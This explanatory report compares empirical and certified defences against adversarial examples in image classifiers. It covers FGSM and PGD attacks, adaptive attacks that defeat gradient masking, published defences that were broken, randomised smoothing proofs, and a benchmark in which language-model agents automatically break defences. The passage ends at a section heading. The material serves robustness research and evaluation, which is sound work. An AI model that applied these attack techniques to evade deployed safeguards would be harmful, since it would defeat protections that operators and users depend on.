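# Certified and empirical defences against adversarial examples: what each can guarantee in deployment

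## Adversarial examples and the two kinds of defence

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice. The best-known cases involve images, but *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) also describes altered recordings that speech recognisers transcribe wrongly and strings of gibberish that get past chatbots' safety training.

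Defences against adversarial examples are either empirical or certified. Developers test an empirical defence by running particular attacks on the model and reporting how often it still answers correctly. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that altering an input within a stated limit cannot change the model's prediction.

### How a small change misleads a classifier

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. It receives a digital image as a list of pixel brightnesses, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A neural network uses these numbers to compute a score for each label, then predicts the label with the highest score. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used in much of this research, has 784 pixels per image and ten possible labels.

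The name "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network return a different label of their choosing. The search worked on every image they tried, for every network they studied. In one demonstration, they altered a set of unrelated pictures so that the network labelled all of them "ostrich".

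Random changes did much less harm than adversarial ones. When Szegedy and colleagues covered digits in so much random noise that a person could hardly read them, a network still classified about half of them correctly. It got none of the adversarial digits right, although those looked almost untouched.

The standard illustration is a picture of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After Goodfellow and colleagues added a faint pattern, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The pattern changed each number in the image by 0.007, which they equate with one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image file. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) puts the change below one step, too small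 for a standard PNG file to store. On that reading, the attack works only for someone who can feed numbers straight into the model.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect using a score that is a weighted sum of the pixels. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε can raise every pixel with a positive weight and lower every pixel with a negative one. This raises the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of pixels. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.05 and an ε of 0.1, changing one typical pixel moves the score by 0.005, while changing all of them in the right directions moves it by about 3.9. Random noise raises some terms and lowers others, so most of its effect cancels out.

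Neural networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave enough like one for the same trick to work. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, computes the alteration η in one step:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the error that training is designed to reduce, θ is the network's parameters, x is the image and y is its correct label. For each pixel, the gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction of change that increases the error. The attacker moves every pixel by ε in that direction.

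More capable models are still vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all describe an altered image of a panda as a dog.

### Threat models and budgets

Any statement about robustness needs a threat model, a set of stated assumptions about what the attacker knows and may change. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Liu, 2022) separates white-box attackers, who have the model's architecture and parameters, from black-box attackers, who can only submit inputs and see the outputs. It also describes attackers who tamper with the training data, but the defences covered here address altered inputs to a finished model.

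Work on certified defences mostly assumes a white-box attacker, according to the survey by Li, Xie and Li (2020), *SoK: Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. This assumption matters little once there is a proof that no alteration within the limit changes the prediction, because even an attacker with full knowledge of the model cannot find one that does.

The limit itself is the budget, written ε. To compare alterations with a budget, researchers measure their size with a norm, a rule that turns a whole list of pixel changes into one number. Two norms dominate. If δ is the list of changes, then:

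- the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|;
- the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).

A value of ε means little without its norm, because the norm determines which changes ε allows. Shifting all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 is a change of size 0.1 in ℓ∞ and 2.8 in ℓ2. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of size 1 in both. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 therefore allows the first change and forbids the second, while an ℓ2 budget of 1 does the reverse.

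The inputs within ε of an image x form a ball around x, though the ℓ∞ version is shaped like a cube. The ball is a rough stand-in for the set of images that look the same to a person. For example, rotating a picture slightly doesn't change its meaning, but Mangal and colleagues note that no such ball describes the set of rotated pictures.

### Local robustness and certifiers

With a norm and a budget in hand, robustness has an exact definition. A classifier F is locally robust at an input x if

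F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Local robustness at x means that the prediction stays the same everywhere in the ball around x. A classifier that is robust at one image may not be robust at another.

The definition also doesn't require the prediction to be correct. A classifier that labels every input "panda" is locally robust at every input but useless. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at radius ε. Li and colleagues require the certificate to guarantee the correct label, whereas Mangal and colleagues require only that the prediction stay constant. This report follows the second usage, which suits deployed systems because the correct labels of their inputs are unknown.

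A certifier is a procedure that tries to prove local robustness at a given input. If it succeeds, the proof is a certificate, and the size of the region that the proof covers is the certified radius. Two properties describe how far to trust the result:

- A certifier is sound if it never approves a prediction that some alteration within the budget can change.
- A certifier is complete if it approves every prediction that no such alteration can change.

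A certifier can trivially be sound by rejecting every case or complete by approving every case, but to be both it must decide every case correctly. For neural networks that problem is NP-complete, so in practice the running time of known methods can grow exponentially with network size. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) adds that a complete certifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, since it leaves some cases unresolved.

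Most certifiers for larger networks therefore keep soundness and give up completeness. Any prediction they approve is safe, but when they refuse one, either an adversarial example exists or the method was too imprecise to prove the prediction safe. Some certifiers also rely on random sampling, and these are sound only with a high probability that the user sets in advance, such as 99.9%.

### Upper and lower bounds on robustness

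The ideal measure of robustness is true robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every alteration within the budget. Nobody can try every alteration, but attacks give an upper bound on this share and certificates give a lower bound.

For a given image, the margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label. The model is robust on that image if the smallest margin anywhere in the ball is above zero. An attack tries particular points in the ball and keeps the lowest margin it finds, which is an upper bound on the true minimum, while a certifier calculates a lower bound.

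Suppose the attack reduces the margin to 0.8 and the certifier's lower bound is −0.3. The true minimum lies somewhere between the two, so we don't know whether the model is vulnerable on this image. A better attack that reached −0.1 would show that it is, and a better certifier that raised the bound to 0.1 would prove that it is not.

The same logic applies to a whole test set. For example, out of 100 test images, a model might classify 60 correctly with a certificate and still classify 72 correctly under the best available attack.

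| Images | Best attack | Certifier | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | failed | proof found | robust |
| 12 | failed | no proof | unknown |
| 28 | succeeded, or the model was wrong to begin with | not relevant | not robust |

The 60 are safe because there is a proof for each. The 28 are lost because there is a wrong answer to point to for each. The remaining 12 could go either way, so true robust accuracy is at least 60% and at most 72%:

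certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

A new attack that breaks five of the twelve lowers the upper figure to 67 and leaves the 60 unchanged. If an attack within the budget broke one of the 60, something would be wrong with the proof or the program that produced it. A stronger attack gives better empirical evidence, as *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) observes, but surviving it doesn't guarantee surviving the next one.

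Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be compared only if both are measured with the same model, images, norm and ε. If ε differs, the two figures are not lower and upper bounds on the same robust accuracy.

Tjeng and colleagues measured how large the gap can be between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. They built a complete certifier and ran it on small MNIST networks, where it could determine for every test image whether an adversarial example existed within the perturbation budget. For one network, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, a strong standard attack left accuracy at 60.8%, while the best earlier certificate guaranteed 37.5%. The exact robust accuracy was 51.0%, so the attack had overestimated it by almost ten points and the certificate had underestimated it by more than thirteen.

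For a network of the same design and a perturbation budget of 0.1, accuracy was at most 95.9% according to the attack, at least 94.2% according to the certificate, and exactly 95.6%. Either method would have given a good enough estimate at that budget. For larger networks, the exact figure is usually impractical to compute, so a developer has only the upper and lower bounds.

### From broken defences to certificates

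Certified defences grew out of frustration with empirical ones. Researchers would publish a defence that stopped existing attacks, and others would then design an attack that defeated it. For example, the developers of defensive distillation, a training method, reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) then introduced new attacks that succeeded against it 100% of the time. The 0.5% figure was accurate for the earlier attacks but a very poor guide to how well the model would resist new ones.

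In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) sought to end the arms race between attacks and defences by calculating a limit on the error that any attack within the budget could cause, instead of testing attacks one at a time. They trained a small network with one hidden layer that misclassified 4.2% of unaltered MNIST digits, and proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could push its error above 35%.

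This guarantee was weak in one sense, since it allowed the model to be wrong a third of the time. The guaranteed limit was also far above the error that attackers could demonstrate. When Tjeng and colleagues examined the network, the standard attack produced an error of only 11.5%. Their own search raised this to 14.4%, and their proofs lowered the upper bound to 30.8%, which still left a wide gap. But the guarantee covered attacks that nobody had yet invented, which no empirical result could do. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes the change as a move from answering particular attacks to ruling out a whole family of them.

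This trade-off has stayed roughly the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep-learning theory, describes empirical robustness as vulnerable to stronger attacks, and certificates as rigorous but often conservative.

A developer can compute certificates before deployment or at run time. Before deployment, they run the certifier on test inputs with known labels, and the resulting certified accuracy estimates the model's average accuracy under attack. At run time, the system runs the certifier on each new input, whose correct label is unknown. If the proof fails, the system can abstain (withhold its prediction) or pass the case to a person. Mangal and colleagues stress that people use "certified" for both, although the first is a claim about a population of inputs and the second is about a single prediction.

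## Empirical defences: what surviving an attack shows

Nearly all the image classifiers that score best against known attacks use adversarial training, in which developers attack a model throughout its training and adjust it to label the attacked images correctly. This method does not prove that the model is robust, so confidence in it depends on how thoroughly people have attacked it after training.

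### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to reduce its average error J on the training images. Adversarial training reduces the error on the worst altered version of each image instead. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, express this as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

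In the inner maximum, the attacker seeks the alteration δ within the budget that causes the largest error on image x with label y. The developer chooses parameters that keep this largest error small, which is the outer minimum.

Solving the inner problem exactly is impractical for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, one round of training typically goes like this:

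1. Take a batch of training images and change each one at random, within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (eight brightness steps in an ordinary image file).
2. Compute the gradient of the error and move every pixel by 2/255 in the direction that increases the error.
3. Move any pixel that is now more than 8/255 from its original value back to that limit. This is the projection.
4. Carry out steps 2 and 3 ten times in all.
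5. Compute the error on the altered images, using their original labels, and update the parameters to reduce it.

Steps 2 and 3 together are

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection. For example, a pixel with an original brightness of 100 out of 255 can move between 92 and 108. If it starts at 103 and the gradient points upwards, it goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts to 108. If the gradient then reverses, the next step takes the pixel down to 106. The fast gradient sign method can't correct itself in this way because it computes the gradient only once.

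Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training because every PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times the computation of an ordinary one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cite a range of 3 to 30 times for training a whole network. They reduced this by training mostly on shrunken images with one-step attacks, then briefly on full-size images with three-step attacks. In one comparison, shrinking the images cut computation by 75% and lowered accuracy under attack by two points. Once trained, the model takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one of the same design.

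Adversarial training also needs a lot of data. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes robust overfitting, in which training past a certain point makes the model worse at resisting attacks on test images, even though its error on the training images is still falling. The best remedy so far is to train on extra images generated by a diffusion model. For one network design, increasing the number of generated images from 1 million to 20 million and training for longer raised accuracy under attack from 64.0% to 67.3%.

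Adversarial training with PGD gives no guarantee because PGD finds a harmful alteration but not necessarily the worst one. A network can learn to resist everything PGD finds and still fail on an alteration PGD missed.

### How testers measure accuracy under attack

The simplest test is to run PGD on a set of test images and count how many the model still classifies correctly. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) credits Madry and colleagues with popularising this measure and warns that the result is sensitive to the attack's settings. Too few steps, or steps of the wrong size, make a model look stronger than it is. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) identifies other sources of error, including unverified attack code and unequal amounts of computation across attacks.

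AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, leaves the tester fewer choices because it is a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning. Two are variants of PGD that adjust their own step size and try to increase different measures of error. A third, FAB, looks for the smallest alteration that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is black-box, so it uses the model's outputs but not its gradients.

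Under AutoAttack, an image counts as a success for the model only if all four attacks fail. If a model classifies 90 of 100 unaltered images correctly, the first attack causes errors on 18 of those, and the other three together cause errors on two more, the model's accuracy under attack is 70%. When Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to published models, many scored much lower than their developers had reported.

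The choice of attack can still shift measured accuracy by about a percentage point. Bartoldson and colleagues note that a 40-step PGD attack gives accuracies about 1% higher than AutoAttack does. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a shortened AutoAttack to save computation, and its accuracies were about 0.5% higher than the official ones.

A standard attack can fail even when adversarial examples are plentiful. For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to follow. This effect, called gradient masking, makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them.

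An empirical defence should be tested with an adaptive attack, which is designed for that particular defence. If the defence uses rounding, the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, then check the resulting images on the real model. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs so that the noise cancels out.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their AutoAttack results. Its maintainers see adaptive attacks as a complement to this standard test. They accept outside evaluations and want to show the best known figure for each model. But adaptive attacks take a lot of time, and nobody can standardise them because each one has to fit a particular defence. The maintainers therefore restrict which models can enter and, according to Huang and colleagues, exclude defences that rely on randomness or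 an optimisation loop at run time, since adaptive attacks frequently break these.

### How published defences fell

Defensive distillation was an early casualty of a pattern that lasted for years. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, list papers that each broke a whole group of defences:

- Carlini and Wagner broke ten in 2017, all of them methods for detecting adversarial examples.
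- Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke eight in 2018, in a paper on masked gradients.
- Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen in 2020.
- Croce and colleagues broke nine in 2022, all of which adapted to their input at run time.

By 2025, later analysis had shown that more than thirty peer-reviewed defences were ineffective. Carlini and colleagues say gradient masking is the most common reason for mistaken claims of robustness.

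By 2020, researchers knew that defences had to be tested with adaptive attacks, and several developers had tried them. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these developers' defences could still be broken. This episode is the most worrying for anyone who relies on a developer's own tests, because a developer can sincerely try to break a defence and miss the attack that works.

Adaptive attacks continued to break defences after AutoAttack became standard. A 2024 defence called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" combined a model's internal signals across several noisy versions of an image, at different resolutions. Attacks on it produced patterns that looked to people like the target class, which suggested that the model relied on meaningful features. However, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) showed that the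 defence had severe gradient masking, and that standard adaptive techniques cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11% at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

An earlier version of their report was itself wrong, because a bug let the attack make changes ten times larger than the budget allowed. Errors like this are fairly easy to catch, because anyone can measure the size of an alteration and run the model on the altered image. A claim that no attack works is much harder to check.

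The record of published attacks is also incomplete. Carlini and colleagues point out that academics don't usually regard breaking one defence as a research contribution, so attack papers tend to look for a flaw that many defences share. A defence may therefore have no published break because no expert has tried to break it.

### Purification and detection at run time

Adversarial training changes the classifier, whereas other empirical defences act on each input as it arrives. Input purification tries to remove the adversarial pattern before classification, for instance by adding noise to the image and then denoising it with a diffusion model. Detection uses a separate test, often a second classifier, to reject suspicious inputs.

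Purifiers and detectors are attractive to someone who has a working model and doesn't want to retrain it. They can also stop attacks prepared against the classifier alone. But a purifier followed by a classifier is still a function from images to labels, and it can have adversarial examples of its own. An attacker who knows about the purifier can search for an alteration that survives the cleaning. An attacker who knows about a detector can search for an image that gets the wrong label and passes the detector.

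Randomness makes purification defences harder to test. If the purifier adds different noise each time, an attack may fail because its gradient came from one unrepresentative run. Huang and colleagues tested a related classifier that relies on the internal features of a diffusion model and on random noise at run time. The classifier's accuracy dropped substantially when the attack averaged gradients over the noise. They also cite work in which adaptive attacks defeated diffusion-based purification, and note that purification requires much more computation for each prediction.

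Empirical defences that act at run time still give no per-input guarantee. A detector accepts an image when it finds nothing suspicious in it, but this doesn't prove anything about the prediction. Diffusion models can form part of a certified defence, but the guarantee then comes from a separate proof about the predictions.

### The best current results

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* traces the rise in CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack on RobustBench, from 44% for the early adversarially trained model of Madry and colleagues to 71% about six years later. Bartoldson and colleagues then reached 74% by training on 300 million generated images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the leading figure as 75.28%.

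The highest published figure for ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, appears to be 71.0%. Wang and colleagues achieved it in 2024 with a billion-parameter model trained on more than a billion images, but the budget was only half as large, at 4/255.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Model | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MeanSparse, the RobustBench leader, in Bunzel | 75.28% |
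| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 74% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Huang and colleagues | 72.03% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues | 71.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | RobustBench leader, in Bunzel | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Huang and colleagues | 56.42% |

These figures are well above what certified defences achieve at the same budgets, but the top CIFAR-10 result deserves some caution. It comes from an adversarially trained network with an added operation, described in *MeanSparse* (2024). Wherever an internal signal is close to its average over the training set, the operation replaces it with that average. This blocks small variations that an attacker might exploit, but it also makes the function flat in those places, which is a known cause of gradient masking. Square Attack offers some protection against overestimating robustness because it needs no gradients. An attack designed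 around the operation would be a stronger test, which matters because the lead over the 74% model is little more than a percentage point.

Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. The leading robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of them correctly, against 99.5% for the best model without adversarial training. Some of that difference comes from network design. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the robust models' accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. A company that deployed a robust model would have lower accuracy on ordinary inputs even if it rarely faced attackers.

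Further scaling looks unpromising on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to models of different sizes trained on different amounts of data, and predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their best model. Running that many operations would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

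In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the images that AutoAttack had produced against their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. The attack had changed about a tenth of the images so much that the original label no longer fitted. A model that keeps the original label on such an image is counted as robust, though a person might call the label wrong. Part of the remaining gap on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from the choice of perturbation budget.

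### Cheap automated attackers

Adaptive attacks used to require scarce expertise. Carlini and colleagues built *AutoAdvExBench* to measure whether language models could carry them out instead. They began with 612,495 papers and narrowed them to 211 distinct defences with public code. Most of the code would not run even after several hours of effort. This left 51 implementations from 46 papers, to which they added 24 tidy versions of known defences from a self-study course.

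For each defence, an AI agent received the code, a budget and 1,000 images to alter. The agent followed the steps a human expert would take. It got the defended model to run, made it differentiable, tried a single gradient step, and then extended this to a repeated attack like PGD. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy on the altered images fell below half of its accuracy on the unaltered ones.

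In the March 2025 results, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises but far fewer of the 51 research implementations (the paper reports nine in one place and six in another). Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke the most research implementations, 11, but only 13 of the exercises. The cost ranged from $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

Most of the failures came before the model could mount a real attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 research implementations to run in the required form, and made 22 of them differentiable. No model broke any of the 16 implementations that used an obsolete version of the TensorFlow software library. These failures are poor evidence that the defences work, because an agent that can't run a defence hasn't tested its robustness.

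Newer models soon did better. The July 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the research implementations, while several agents combined broke 87% and 37%. Those models are well over a year old, so the figures probably understate what an attacker can automate today.

Later work on language models suggests the same conclusion. The agents in *Claudini* (2026) devised attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes coding assistants that read a defence's code and wrote attacks tailored to it.

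The claim that no known attack works against a defence is better evidence that the defence is sound when attackers are better at finding flaws. Suppose that 80 of 100 new defences have a serious flaw, and that an automated attacker finds 37% of the flaws. About 70 defences survive, of which 50 are flawed, so the flawed share falls only from 80% to about 71%. If the attacker finds 87% of the flaws instead, about 30 defences survive and only a third of them are flawed.

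When an agent can run a competent attack for a few dollars, developers have little excuse for not testing their defences, and users can't assume that attackers lack the skill to break them. This makes untested defences less credible and well-tested ones more credible. But the evidence from testing can go out of date quickly, because newer agents may find attacks that earlier ones missed.

### What the figure supports, and what would refute it

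In the leading CIFAR-10 result, AutoAttack left 75.28% of the test images correctly classified when it could change each pixel by up to 8/255. This figure is an upper bound on true robust accuracy for those images, and only an estimate for new images of the same kind. If the camera, the lighting or the mix of objects changes in deployment, the estimate may no longer apply.

Accuracy under attack at one budget also doesn't carry over to other budgets. One ImageNet model from Huang and colleagues scored 56.4% at the ℓ∞ budget it was trained for, 4/255, but 67.5% at 2/255 and 47.6% at an ℓ2 budget of 2.0. Even when the budget is right, an operator can't tell from an average of 75% which incoming images belong to the other 25%.

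Accuracy under attack is an average over the test images, so a single adversarial example can't refute a reported figure. A model with 75% accuracy under attack has already failed on a quarter of the images. To show that the figure overstates the model's robustness, someone has to find a stronger attack that lowers accuracy on the same images, as Zhang and colleagues did.

A certificate, by contrast, is false if even one alteration inside its radius changes the prediction. Certifiers that rely on random sampling have a small stated error rate, so refuting the method takes more false certificates than that rate would produce.

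*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* applies both standards in one experiment. The auditors created canaries by giving some CIFAR-10 training images wrong but plausible labels. After training the model, they kept the canaries whose wrong labels it had learned and looked for a small alteration that would make the model predict the correct label.

With adversarial training and 1% canaries, this worked for 91% of the learned canaries at a budget of 8/255, while ordinary attacks changed the label of only 37% of correctly classified images at the same budget. Yet accuracy under attack on the test set was about 51%, close to the 49% of a model trained without canaries, so the average did not reveal the group of images on which the model was extremely fragile.

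This doesn't refute the 51% figure, which doesn't describe the weakest cases. The canaries are also unusual because the rest of the training data pulls the model towards their correct labels, which probably makes it easier to restore a correct label than to induce a wrong one. The experiment is better evidence that robustness varies greatly between inputs than that ordinary images are as fragile as canaries.

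The auditors then tried two certified defences. The first uses random noise, and its average certified ℓ2 radius was 0.449 for ordinary images but 0.061 for canaries. The second computes bounds on the network's outputs, and its average certified ℓ∞ radius was 0.046 for ordinary images but 0.009 for canaries. Attacks with larger budgets restored the correct labels of roughly 30% of the learned canaries, but no attack succeeded inside a certified radius. Under the second defence, about 4.6% of the canaries had a certified radius of zero, so no guarantee covered them.

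## How a certificate is computed

Since nobody can try every alteration within the budget, certifiers calculate a limit on how fast a model's output can change as its input changes. Randomised smoothing finds that limit by taking a vote over noisy copies of the input. Bound propagation tracks the range of values each neuron can take. Lipschitz methods use a single cap on how steeply the scores can change anywhere.

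### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f, called the base classifier, into a new classifier g. To classify an image x, g makes many copies of it, adds fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy, and runs f on them all. The noise follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation σ. The prediction of g is the label that f returns most often:

g(x) = the label c with the highest probability P( f(x + noise) = c )

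Suppose f returns the most common label with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the prediction of g then stays the same under every alteration with an ℓ2 size below

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. If σ is 0.5 and f labels 99% of the noisy copies "panda" and 1% "gibbon", then R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16.

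For simplicity, suppose there are only two labels, "panda" and "gibbon". An attacker who shifts the image by δ also shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ. The base classifier f still gives each point the same label, but the cloud now covers different points, so the share of "panda" votes may fall. Cohen and colleagues showed that, of all base classifiers that start with 99% "panda" votes, the one that loses them fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with all the "gibbon" points on the side towards which the attacker is moving.

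For that worst-case classifier, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the original image, a distance of 1.16. After a shift of size ‖δ‖, the share of "panda" votes is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ )

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. A shift of 1.0 leaves "panda" with 63% of the vote. A shift of 1.16 puts the centre of the cloud on the boundary and ties the vote. No other base classifier with the same starting share can lose votes faster, so the radius holds whatever f is.

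Cohen and colleagues also showed that nobody can certify a larger radius from pA and pB alone, since the flat-boundary classifier has those same probabilities and fails just beyond R. A real network may be robust beyond R, because the noisy copies it misclassifies needn't all lie in one direction. The formula can't account for this, as pA and pB are the only information it uses about the network.

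The idea of certifying a vote under noise came from privacy research. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, borrowed a technique that adds noise to a computation on a database, so that changing one record can't change the distribution of results very much. They treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. Their certificate requires the top label's average score to exceed

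e²ᵃ × (runner-up's average score) + (1 + eᵃ) × b

where a and b describe how strongly the noise hides a change within the budget. If a is 0.5, b is 0.05 and the runner-up averages 0.2, the top label needs an average above 0.68. The formula from Cohen and colleagues gives a larger radius for the same noise and votes.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it by sampling:

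1. Run f on a small batch of noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Run f on a much larger, fresh batch and count how often that label appears.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on pA, which is a value that the true pA exceeds with, say, 99.9% probability.
4. If the bound is above 0.5, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 uses a fresh batch because reusing the first batch's votes would overstate the support for a label that won by luck. The 0.1% chance of error comes from the sampling and applies to each certificate separately.

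Step 4 uses a simplified formula, which assumes that every vote against the top label goes to one other label. This is harmless when there are two labels, but when there are many it can make the certified radius much smaller than it needs to be. If "panda" gets 60% of the votes and the runner-up gets 5%, with σ at 0.5, the full formula gives a radius of 0.47 and the simplified one gives 0.13.

The number of noisy copies also limits the radius. Even if all 1,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on pA is only 0.993, which limits the radius to 1.23 at this noise level. With 100,000 copies, the limit rises only to 1.91.

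A system that needs a label but no radius can use far fewer copies, and it abstains if the two leading labels are too close to separate statistically. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker whose alteration is slightly smaller than R can't change the winning label but may be able to bring the vote so close to a tie that the system usually abstains.

### What smoothing certifies

The certificate applies only to g, the vote. An operator who certifies the vote but then runs f once on the original image to save time has no guarantee.

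The noise is also much larger than the alterations it protects against. A 224 × 224 colour image contains 150,528 numbers, so noise with a σ of 0.5 typically moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 194, compared with a certified radius of 1.16. Raising σ allows larger radii but destroys more of the image, which makes g less accurate.

Gaussian noise naturally suits the ℓ2 norm. An ℓ2 certificate also implies an ℓ∞ certificate, but a weak one, because changing each of n numbers by r produces an ℓ2 change of r√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, an ℓ2 radius of 1.16 covers ℓ∞ changes of up to about 5/255. For the 224 × 224 image, the same radius covers less than one brightness step.

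### Denoised smoothing

Ordinary classifiers do badly under this much noise because they were trained without it. Their votes spread across more classes, which lowers pA, and the certifier returns a tiny radius or abstains. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on noisy images.

*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) leaves an existing classifier unchanged and puts a denoiser in front of it, so each noisy copy is denoised before it is classified. The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier, so the denoiser and the classifier together can serve as f.

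The denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added, whereas the input purifiers described earlier have to remove the attacker's pattern. If the denoiser does this poorly, pA falls and the certified radius shrinks, but the certificate is still valid.

Salman and colleagues trained some denoisers to reproduce the original image as closely as possible, and others to make the classifier return the label it had given the original image. The second method worked better on CIFAR-10. For classifiers they could only query, they trained the denoiser using substitute classifiers instead, and they applied this approach to commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

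Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided training a denoiser too, by using a publicly available diffusion model. Diffusion models learn to predict a clean image from a noisy one at many different noise levels, or timesteps. At timestep t, the model expects the image scaled by √αₜ plus noise of variance 1 − αₜ, where αₜ falls as t rises. To use it for smoothing, the defender finds the timestep at which

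σ² = (1 − αₜ) / αₜ

then multiplies the noisy image by √αₜ and runs the denoiser. If σ is 1 on the model's own pixel scale, αₜ has to be 0.5. That scale runs from −1 to 1, so the defender halves the resulting radius to express it on the usual scale of 0 to 1.

A diffusion model normally generates an image in hundreds of small steps. Carlini and colleagues found that a single step gave the classifier better images and took much less computation. They argue that the first step already has all the available information about the original image, while later steps add new noise and can only lose some of it. The method certified 71% of ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 with no retraining.

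Even a good denoiser produces images that differ somewhat from the classifier's training images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses this mismatch. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) looks at another limitation, the use of one σ for every image. The standard proof requires the same σ at x and x + δ, so a system can't simply choose the best σ for each image. Both methods still use diffusion models as denoisers.

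### Pushing intervals through a network

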